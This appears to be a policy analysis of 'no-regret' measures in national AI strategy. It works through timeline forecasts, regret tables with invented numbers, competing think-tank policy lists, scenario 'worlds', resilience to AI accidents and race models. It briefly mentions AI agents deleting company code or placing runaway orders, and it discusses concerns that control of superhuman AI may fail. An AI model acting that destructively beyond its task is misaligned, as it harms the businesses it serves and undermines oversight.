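# No-regret policies in national AI strategy: which ones pay off whatever the pace of AI, and where they stop

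## What is a no-regret policy?

A no-regret policy is one whose benefits exceed its costs, compared with not adopting it, in every case considered. The idea appeals to people who work on national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy because governments have to set policy without knowing whether very powerful systems will come in two years, in twenty or not at all. Chorev and Predd argued in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that nobody can know AI's exact path in advance, and that national security leaders need plans they can adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology.

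Supporters of no-regret policies say that some measures would be worth having in any future. Their examples include more electricity, faster permitting, domestic chip factories, skilled immigration, technical experts in government and better protection of AI models from theft. This is a strong claim, and whether it holds depends a good deal on which futures are considered and what counts as a drawback.

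### Compute, frontier models, weights and timelines

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which are housed in large numbers in data centers and use a lot of electricity. This is why arguments about AI policy are often about power lines and chip factories.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the cost of training one at between $100 million and $1 billion. (The report is from RAND, an American research organisation. Language models drafted most of it, and researchers revised and fact-checked it.) Few companies can pay that much, and most of those that can are American.

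Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well, so they hold most of what the developer paid for. They are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it has the model and needs only enough compute to run it.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. In this report, "very powerful AI" means roughly the same thing. Forecasters do not all use the same definition, which explains some of the difference between their dates.

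### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It calls this milestone an "automated coder". In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of reaching it by mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave even odds by mid-2030. Three months earlier their dates had been late 2029 and early 2032. In August the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again, and Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster there, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

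For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about something much broader, a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert sees an even chance of it by 2050 and a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, put the even chance at 2047. People who quote these dates tend to leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their even chance gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

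Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expects AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

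The mid-2028 and 2050 forecasts predict different things, so the twenty-two years between them don't measure how far the two groups of forecasters disagree. They use different definitions of advanced AI, and an AI that replaces programmers might still be a poor lawyer. Definitions alone can move a date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, while the institute asked its panel what will happen.

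Some of the disagreement is still real. Hassabis also uses a demanding definition, yet his date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's. He leads a business that sells AI, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously. But recent progress has been closer to what people with short timelines expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours.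 METR, which measures this, recorded 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-range questions may not be accurate about AGI, and nobody has a track record of predicting an event that has not happened. A finance ministry would be gambling if it chose either 2028 or 2050 as its planning date.

### Worth doing anyway

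The phrase became established in climate policy in the 1990s, when governments faced a similar problem because they could not tell how much damage warming would do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined "no regrets" measures in its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change. These are measures whose benefits to society, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost even without counting the benefits of limiting climate change. They were also called "measures worth doing anyway". For example, insulating a drafty house saves the owner money on heating whatever the climate does. The IPCC reported agreement that energy efficiency could improve by perhaps 10 to 30% beyond existing trends, over two to three decades, at zero or negative net cost.

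An economist will ask why nobody has already taken the gains from a no-regret policy if they are free. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a section of its 2001 assessment, answers this using a production frontier, the most that an economy can produce from its resources. If the economy is already on the frontier, every cut in emissions reduces output, so no-regret options cannot exist. But an economy may be below the frontier because people lack information, prices are distorted, or regulation is bad. A policy that fixes such a problem can then cut emissions and raise output at once, provided the fix costs less than the benefit it brings. Likewise, anyone who claims that a new transmission line or a larger visa program is a no-regret policy is also claiming that some market or institution is failing now, and should be able to name the failure.

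In one respect, no-regret policies are harder to identify for AI than for climate change. The climate economists could set a policy's climate benefit to zero, calculate once whether it still paid off, and treat any climate benefit as a bonus, because insulation does not make warming worse. A policy that strengthens a country's AI industry might make some futures worse, for instance by speeding up a race with a rival state, so its costs and benefits need to be calculated separately for each future. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) ends with "several no-regret steps" for the United States, and others have drawn up their own lists.

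A low-regret policy, unlike a no-regret one, loses a little in some cases and gains much more in others. Fire insurance is an example, since in most years the holder pays the premium and receives no payout.

A reversible policy is one that a government can undo with little loss when it learns more, though it may still be a bad policy while it lasts. A visa quota is reversible because a government can lower it the next year, whereas the money spent on a half-built power plant cannot be recovered. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC noted that a broader definition of "no regrets" could also require that a policy not prevent better outcomes later, through lock-in or irreversible effects, and that the climate literature had not taken this up. Waiting can also close off options. The IPCC's 1995 summary weighed the risk of scrapping plants early without good reason against the risk that delay might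 force faster emissions cuts and more scrapping later.

A robust policy does acceptably well over a wide range of cases, including ones its designers did not expect. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes robustness as whether policies and institutions keep functioning when assumptions fail, signals are ambiguous or conditions shift. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems among the investments that are robust across scenarios. They contrast these with choices that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. "No-regret" is a more demanding label in one sense, because a no-regret policy must do better than the status quo in every case, which a robust policy need not do. The improvement can be very small, however.

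### Four cases

The phrase "every case considered" means little until the cases are listed, and there is no agreed list for AI policy. The rest of this report uses four cases, which are not taken from any published study and have no probabilities assigned to them.

In the first scenario, early arrival, very powerful AI comes within about three years. This disadvantages any policy with a long lead time, the time between adopting a policy and its first material effect. For example, a power plant that opens in year six doesn't help a government that needed it in year two. In the second scenario, slow progress, very powerful AI takes ten years or more, and a policy has to be justified by its ordinary economic benefits in the meantime.

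The third case is an investment bust, in which AI spending collapses. The danger is a stranded asset, meaning a plant, line or factory that somebody must still pay for after demand for it fails to appear. The fourth case is an agreed slowdown, in which leading states decide to slow frontier development. Some of the capacity a government built for rapid AI progress would then become useless, while some, such as experts who can check what other countries are doing, might become more valuable.

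The list omits the years between three and ten, where results presumably fall between those of the first two cases. It also omits a war that cuts off foreign chip supplies, which would make domestic chip factories considerably more valuable. The cases can overlap, since a bust could well cause slow progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasts don't help with the fourth case because they exclude government slowdowns by design.

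### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is choosing between policy X, policy Y and doing nothing. The numbers below are invented and show each policy's benefits minus its costs, in arbitrary units, compared with doing nothing.

| Net benefit (invented) | Early arrival | Slow progress | Investment bust | Agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | +5 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Policy Y | +8 | +4 | −3 | −2 |
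| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X beats doing nothing in all four cases, so X is a no-regret policy. Y loses in two of them, so Y is not.

In decision theory, however, regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given case and what the best available choice would have yielded. In the early-arrival case, the best choice is Y, which yields 8. A government that chose X gets 5, so its regret is 3. The other regrets are calculated the same way.

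| Regret (invented) | Early arrival | Slow progress | Investment bust | Agreed slowdown | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy Y | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Doing nothing | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

X, the no-regret policy, can therefore have up to 3 units of regret. In everyday use, "no-regret" describes how a policy compares with doing nothing, but the theorist measures regret against the best thing the government could have done. X's largest regret is still the smallest of the three, but this won't be true of every no-regret policy. If Y lost only half a unit in each of the two bad cases, it would be a low-regret policy with a largest regret of 1.5, half that of X.

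Good probabilities for the four cases could settle the choice, but nobody has them. If all four are equally likely, X averages 2.25 and Y 1.75. If early arrival has a probability of one half and the rest is split evenly, Y averages about 3.8 and X about 3.2. Someone who believes Hassabis should therefore lean towards Y, and someone who believes the expert panel should lean towards X. A no-regret policy is attractive because both can support it.

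They may overlook opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose a policy Z costs the same as X and yields +6, +3, +2 and +2. X is still a no-regret policy by the definition, because it beats doing nothing in all four cases. But Z beats X in every case, so a government that could afford only one would regret choosing X whatever happened. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that resources spent on preparing for speculative AGI scenarios are not available for present problems. They add that anyone can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to a catastrophic risk.

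Whether a policy counts as no-regret also depends on which cases are considered. Without the bust and the slowdown, Y becomes a no-regret policy with a larger payoff than X. An official who thinks AI spending will never collapse has in effect left out the bust, perhaps without noticing.

Whether a policy is no-regret also depends on its size. Say that X costs 2 in every case and brings benefits of 7, 4, 3 and 3. Doubling it raises the cost to 4, but the second half of the money usually buys less than the first, so the benefits might rise only to 10, 5, 3 and 3. The doubled policy nets +6, +1, −1 and −1 and fails the test. Similarly, the first new transmission line into a crowded region may relieve a shortage that exists today, while the tenth pays off only if the data centers are built. One therefore cannot test "more electricity" as a policy without knowing how much more.

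Finally, whether a policy is no-regret depends on whose costs count. If the cost of 2 is only what the treasury pays, and households pay another 2 through their electricity bills, the original X nets +3, 0, −1 and −1, so it is a no-regret policy for the treasury but not for the country. The same question arises with costs that fall on other countries. The IPCC included "cost to society" in its definition in 1995, but in 2001 it found that most studies had still left out some of the external costs and the costs of putting the policies into effect.

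## Which AI policies have been called no-regret, and by whom?

Few of the people who recommend these policies call them "no-regret", but Mazarr and Agachi do. They surveyed existing AI strategy documents, outlined six archetypal strategies for the United States, and ended with no-regret steps that they see as the first foundations of a fuller strategy, though their abstract doesn't name the steps. Others make similar claims in different words, and some of those claims are weaker.

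In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose ways for the US government to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They use the weaker term "low-regret" and chose measures that meet five criteria. The criterion closest to "no regret" is that a measure should impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. A measure that cost little and achieved nothing would therefore meet this criterion.

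Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate well later. They expect this to work in many different futures, but concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off. A government would then have paid for staff and reporting systems it hardly used, a small loss that makes the policies low-regret at best.

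The boldest wording comes from a joint essay by two groups with opposite forecasts. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list actions they consider sensible "in any possible future world". One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, and the other wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did.

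The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, belongs in the comparison because it is government policy and contains several measures that other people defend as no-regret. It doesn't claim that its measures suit every future, and it calls itself a roadmap to victory in an AI race. In the introduction, which the think tank CNAS (2025) republished with annotations, the administration promises vast AI infrastructure, the energy to power it and less red tape.

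The fifth list comes from Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), they say that a few priorities hold across most of the futures they consider.

In the table below, "yes" marks a policy that the document prominently supports. A dash doesn't mean that the document opposes the policy or never mentions it, since some of these documents are long and cover many topics.

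| Policy | AI Action Plan | Sullivan and Feldman | Fist and colleagues | Winter and Bullock | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and data centers | Yes | Yes | Data centers | – | – |
| Faster permitting | Yes | – | For data centers | – | – |
| Chips and other manufacturing | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Skilled people from abroad | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Protecting models from theft | – | In some futures | Yes | – | – |
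| Expertise and AI testing in government | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wider use of AI, at home or abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Resilience to AI-caused disruption | In part | In some futures | Yes | – | In part |

Support for building things comes mainly from people focused on competition between countries, while support for gathering information through reporting duties and whistleblower protections comes mainly from people focused on governing AI companies. No policy gets a "yes" in every column, but two get four out of five: expertise and testing in government, and wider use of AI. The joint essay by the two opposed camps doesn't mention power lines, chip factories or visas. It wasn't about industrial policy, so the omission isn't evidence against those measures, but nobody can cite the two camps' agreement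 in support of them either.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman explain more fully than the others how they arrived at their list. They think every confident argument about AI policy contains a hidden assumption about the future, and they try to expose these assumptions with three questions, each with two possible answers.

They first ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or level off for a long time. They call the second outcome "bounded and jagged" intelligence because progress reaches limits and is uneven, so a system might excel at mathematics but have poor judgment. If superintelligence is coming, even a narrow lead could be decisive, and huge spending on frontier AI makes sense. If it isn't, a government does better to get existing AI into wide use.

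The second question is how easily a rival can catch up. A rival might steal model weights, get good results from older hardware, or use distillation (training a cheaper model to imitate a better one). Catching up is harder if the leader's advantage lies in chips, data centers and experienced people. The third question is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later.

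Sullivan and Feldman consider three questions with two possible answers each, and ask what Washington should do in each of the eight resulting combinations.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Washington's main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that others will distrust, with room to slow down for safety |
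| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defenses against capabilities that spread everywhere |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses or to block others |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and get AI into wide use early |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Entrench a comfortable lead and spread the gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
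| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default, as in the contest over 5G |

They expect compute, energy, basic research, talent (homegrown and from abroad) and manufacturing to remain priorities in most of these worlds, along with risk management, the spread of American systems and work with allies. The physical items are on the list because training a superintelligence takes chips and electricity, and so does selling ordinary AI services to half the world.

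The value of other policies depends on the world. In World 1, Washington would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect model weights and data centers against theft and sabotage. In World 7, it might do nearly the opposite. If copying were easy and the spread of AI inevitable, Sullivan and Feldman write, "secrecy would offer little return", and the United States might do better to release safe versions of its systems so that other countries use those instead of Chinese ones. Export controls would also bring less benefit in that world, and in extreme cases could hinder the spread of American technology. In World 3, the value of export controls depends on why copying is easy. They are close to useless if China has built its own supply of AI chips, but they still delay China if it relies on theft or distillation.

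This is a serious warning against listing protection of AI models as no-regret, but it has a weak point, because theft is one of the things that make catching up easy. If a country's models are easy to copy mainly because they are badly guarded, better security would make catching up harder, and secrecy would no longer be pointless. Secrecy is pointless only where rivals would catch up anyway, through distillation or their own research.

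Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American decisions affect which world comes about, for instance by making catch-up harder. This is a problem for any world-by-world comparison of policies, which assumes that the choice of policy doesn't change the world it is judged in. Suppose a policy gains the country 2 units whether or not China races, but adopting it sets off a race that does 10 units of harm. The policy looks good in every world considered, but adopting it leaves the country 8 units worse off.

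### How much the eight worlds test

The eight worlds only partly cover the four cases used here. The worlds with superintelligence resemble early arrival but have no dates, so a power plant that takes six years to build is never counted as too late. The bounded worlds resemble slow progress. No world is defined by an investment bust. Sullivan and Feldman mention that investors may panic and declare a bubble too early, and that private money would be scarce where copying is easy, but they don't ask who would then pay for the half-used data centers. They treat an agreed slowdown as a move that Washington and Beijing might attempt in Worlds 1 and 3, and expect it to be fragile in World 1 and hard to enforce in World 3.

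They also leave out quantities. Energy may well be a priority in seven or eight worlds, but the right amount in World 1 could be several times the right amount in World 8, where they expect AI investment to follow projected revenue and the security case for public spending to be weaker. They have shown that more energy is probably the right direction, but a government that built enough energy capacity for World 1 and found itself in World 8 could regret it a good deal.

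They say "most" worlds, not all, and admit that the importance of each priority varies. They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the most dangerous of the others, rather than adopt only policies that work in every world. Officials would sort policies by whether they work in several worlds, whether a later government could reverse them, and whether they would do damage if the chosen world proved wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another. A no-regret list is one product of this procedure, and perhaps not the most important.

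In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) divides the field into people who expect AGI soon, people who expect AI to spread sector by sector, and people who are reminded of the dot-com bubble. He argues that near-term American strategy should align with one of these views. If AGI is imminent, he thinks the United States should go all-out to get it. Somebody who agreed with him would think a no-regret list would leave the country underprepared for whatever happens. But picking one view is a gamble when the forecasts are so far apart.

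### Does agreement show that a policy is robust?

When people with opposite forecasts support the same measure, their agreement suggests, but does not prove, that it will pay off whoever is right. The joint essay is the best available example. Its contributors from the *AI 2027* side gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything humans can. Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet both sides want frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and more research on alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They agree that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, that its spread through the economy is generally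 good, and that governments should watch for a company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

This is better evidence than a petition because each camp has a good understanding of the future it expects and could have objected. But it supports a narrower conclusion than one about "any possible future world".

One reason is that the two camps agree about the near future. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. All of the authors thought that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, that it would still fail at some everyday tasks, and that AI as capable as top humans would probably not arrive before 2029. People who expect the next three years to go the same way will naturally favor similar policies. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that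 the policies are robust if their short-term forecasts had differed as much as their long-term ones.

Neither camp argued for the investment-bust scenario either. All the authors expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet. AI could still go through a bust, as the internet did, but nothing in the essay suggests that they checked their list against one. Most of the items would probably still be worth having in a bust, because an audit rule costs little when there are few new models to audit.

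People can also agree that a policy is worthwhile but disagree about how much of it is needed. Everyone in the joint essay supports alignment research. The *AI 2027* team considers it extremely important, because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as systems become superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, call it helpful and put more trust in those other controls. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the view that control is enough without alignment, as well as the view that governments shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* includes a section on why a middle ground is hard to find. The two camps might agree on much less if they had to write a budget together.

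### Shared goals and cheap policies

Authors who disagree about timelines may still share a goal, and then their agreement shows only that a policy serves that goal. Most of the American lists are based on the assumption that the United States should lead. The White House wants "global AI dominance". Sullivan and Feldman define success partly as extending American advantages over China, in all eight worlds. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) has the goal in its title and lists people from companies including the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. They may be sincere about what American leadership requires, but people who sell chips are not independent judges of whether more compute is needed. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the think tank CSIS, invites readers to doubt that there is a race worth winning, and those who do have less reason to accept these lists.

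In a submission to the government's consultation on the Action Plan, Wichita State University (2025) proposed "winning at all costs" on semiconductors, energy and security, together with restraint on new algorithms. The physical items are familiar from other proposals, and the restraint makes this one more cautious about AI than most. But the goal of winning at all costs makes it the opposite of a no-regret policy, which has to be worth its cost whatever the pace of AI.

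The other suspicion is that lists converge on whatever is politically easy. Winter and Bullock argue that even people who want much stricter rules should support their proposals, because the proposals have a realistic chance of becoming law and a treaty against frontier AI doesn't. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, which few people would oppose. If authors drop every policy that somebody would fight over, the remaining ones might be robust, or they might just be too small for anyone to oppose.

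Some of the agreement is very general. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: an environment in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives and a security order stable enough to let people build it. Hardly anyone would object to these, but a finance ministry couldn't say what either one costs or when it would pay off.

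Technical expertise in government is the policy least affected by these doubts. Its supporters include both camps of the joint essay and people with quite different politics. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the conservative America First Policy Institute complains that the federal government lacked the staff and technical capacity to foresee trends such as AI's growing demand for energy. The proposed budgets are also similar. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and report that the America First Policy Institute suggested $50 million to $100 million. These amounts are no more than the $100 million at the low end of Sarma and colleagues' cost range for training a single frontier model. Because the policy is cheap, though, agreement on it is little help in deciding whether a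 government should underwrite power plants.

The list from Fist and colleagues is harder to dismiss as harmless, because it includes tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would cost American companies sales. Fist and colleagues also give unusual attention to the possibility of an agreed slowdown. They propose work on technology that would let rival states check how each other's AI chips are being used without exposing secrets, and say that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this. In most futures such technology might go unused, but in a slowdown it could determine whether an agreement is possible, so developing it is a good example of a low-regret policy.

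### Resilience, a candidate that few lists develop

Some of the lists include resilience, but usually as protection against attack. Fist and colleagues, for instance, propose using AI to repair insecure software and spending $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens. They say much less about accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a company's code or entering thousands of orders for a part instead of one.

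Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks governments should treat the ability to absorb AI accidents as a source of national advantage. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. AI agents act fast and often work inside such systems. Losses from the resulting accidents therefore reduce what a country gains from AI.

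Jackson finds that national strategies don't treat good AI risk management as a way to get ahead of other countries. This is true even of the US Action Plan and China's latest plans, which contain measures against AI risk, and of the European Commission, which puts a great deal of weight on safety.

To show how it could be, he compares the winner of the race to advanced AI with a runner-up that starts later and has accident costs 5% lower. In an example with invented numbers, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the winner 97 and the runner-up about 92. The winner therefore nets 3 a year and the runner-up nearly 8. A ten-year head start gives the winner 30, which the runner-up makes up about six years after it starts. If the winner's accident costs were 103, it would lose 3 every year, while the runner-up would still gain about 2.

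The result depends on losses from accidents being nearly as large as the benefits. If the winner loses only 20 a year to accidents, it nets 80 and the runner-up 81, so closing a ten-year gap would take 800 years. Jackson recognizes that resilience matters less when accidents are rare and small, and he thinks the incidents so far have been fairly modest. The case for resilience is therefore much better as ordinary prudence than as a route to national advantage, which is speculative.

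Many of the measures he suggests would be useful in all four cases. Companies can limit what an AI agent has permission to do and how fast it can act. Power grid operators can keep a way to run the grid without AI, and data centers can develop the ability to shut off one misbehaving system without cutting off every customer. Better cybersecurity protects against ordinary criminals even if AI spending collapses. In a slowdown, the AI systems already in use would still make mistakes.

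Market failure can also explain why companies haven't done all this already. A company that deploys a careless agent may harm its customers and suppliers as well as itself, so it doesn't bear the full cost of its carelessness. A careful company may hesitate to spend money on protection if a less careful company can still bring it down. Jackson draws this point from research on infrastructure protection after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Advocates of a no-regret policy need to identify this kind of failure.

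The scale of these precautions still matters. Limiting an agent's permissions costs little, but keeping trained staff in a manual control room alongside an automated one costs money every year. If AI turns out to be reliable, or if a bust means the grid operator never automates much, a large backup program would have cost a lot to guard against accidents that didn't happen.

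## How can a policy at home speed up a race abroad?

Electricity for data centers, chip factories and visas for researchers could all help a country build its next AI model sooner. Policies that provide them can feed racing, in which rivals speed up AI development and accept more risk because each fears the other's lead. Few precautions against AI accidents would alarm a rival state, since a measure such as a manual control room for the power grid does not speed up anyone's AI development. A policy's budget does not include the added risk from racing, part of which falls on people in other countries.

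### Four routes from a domestic policy to a race

A policy at home can speed up a race most directly by relieving a shortage of the compute, electricity or skilled people that frontier developers need. Developers can then build the next model sooner, whether or not anyone abroad notices. The size of the effect depends on which shortage is holding them back. If they have plenty of power but too few chips, another power plant does little for frontier development.

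A policy can also change the size of a lead. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had about 15%. New American data centers would widen that gap, while the theft of an American model would immediately narrow the gap between the two countries' models. People disagree about whether a wider lead eases or intensifies a race.

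A policy can also speed up a race by changing what a rival believes, even if nothing gets built. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Chinese planners can respond to that recommendation whether or not Congress funds the program. Similarly, if Washington presents a power plant as a weapon in an AI race, Beijing may respond to that claim even if the plant ends up powering steel mills.

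Finally, a policy can create industries and debts that make a later slowdown harder. CSIS cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1% to US economic growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. CSIS also expects coalitions of companies to push for deregulation in both energy and AI. A government that wanted to slow frontier development would have to act against the interests of those companies, their lenders, their workers and the towns that tax them.

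A policy can do well on one route and badly on another. Guarding a model against theft adds no inputs but preserves a lead. A subsidy for data centers adds inputs, widens a lead, worries a rival and creates debts.

### The security dilemma

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This can happen even if no state wants a conflict. One state arms because it is nervous, its neighbor sees the weapons but not the motive and arms too, and both end up less secure.

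Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when they would gain little by exploiting others, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The dilemma is also milder when defense has the advantage over offense and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. For example, neighbors find a fortress less threatening than a tank division because it cannot be used to invade them.

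AI does badly on the second of these, because a data center that trains a tutoring program looks much like one that trains a system for cyberattacks, and may be the same one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A nervous government will therefore tend to assume the worst. It is less clear whether AI favors attackers. Some analysts fear that it could help a state find an enemy's missile submarines or invent new biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even with superintelligence.

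It is also unclear whether there is a race to speed up. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the American tech industry, which has an interest in it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But China could still feel compelled to race if it became convinced that the United States was racing. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, a policy's effect on China's beliefs may matter more than its other effects abroad, because a policy that would add slightly to an existing race could help to start one.

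### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why rivals cut corners. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

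A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, which will seldom change the result. When µ is 0.1, that one point outweighs any advantage in skill.

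Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of *n* equal teams wins one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so teams cut safety to that level, or keep total safety (*s* = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both make disaster more likely.

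Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
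| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. However, when both enmity and µ are low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

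When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a team that leads by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster, while a team that leads by 1 takes every precaution. This seems to support any policy that strengthens the leader.

But capabilities in the model are fixed before the race begins, so no team can respond to another's investment. Suppose a government's policy adds 0.2 to that lead of 0.4, which cuts the risk to 40%. If the rival government responds with a program that also adds 0.2, the risk returns to 60% and both have spent the money. If the rival is alarmed enough to add 0.4, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The sizes of these programs are invented. The security dilemma gives reason to expect some response, but nobody knows how large it would be.

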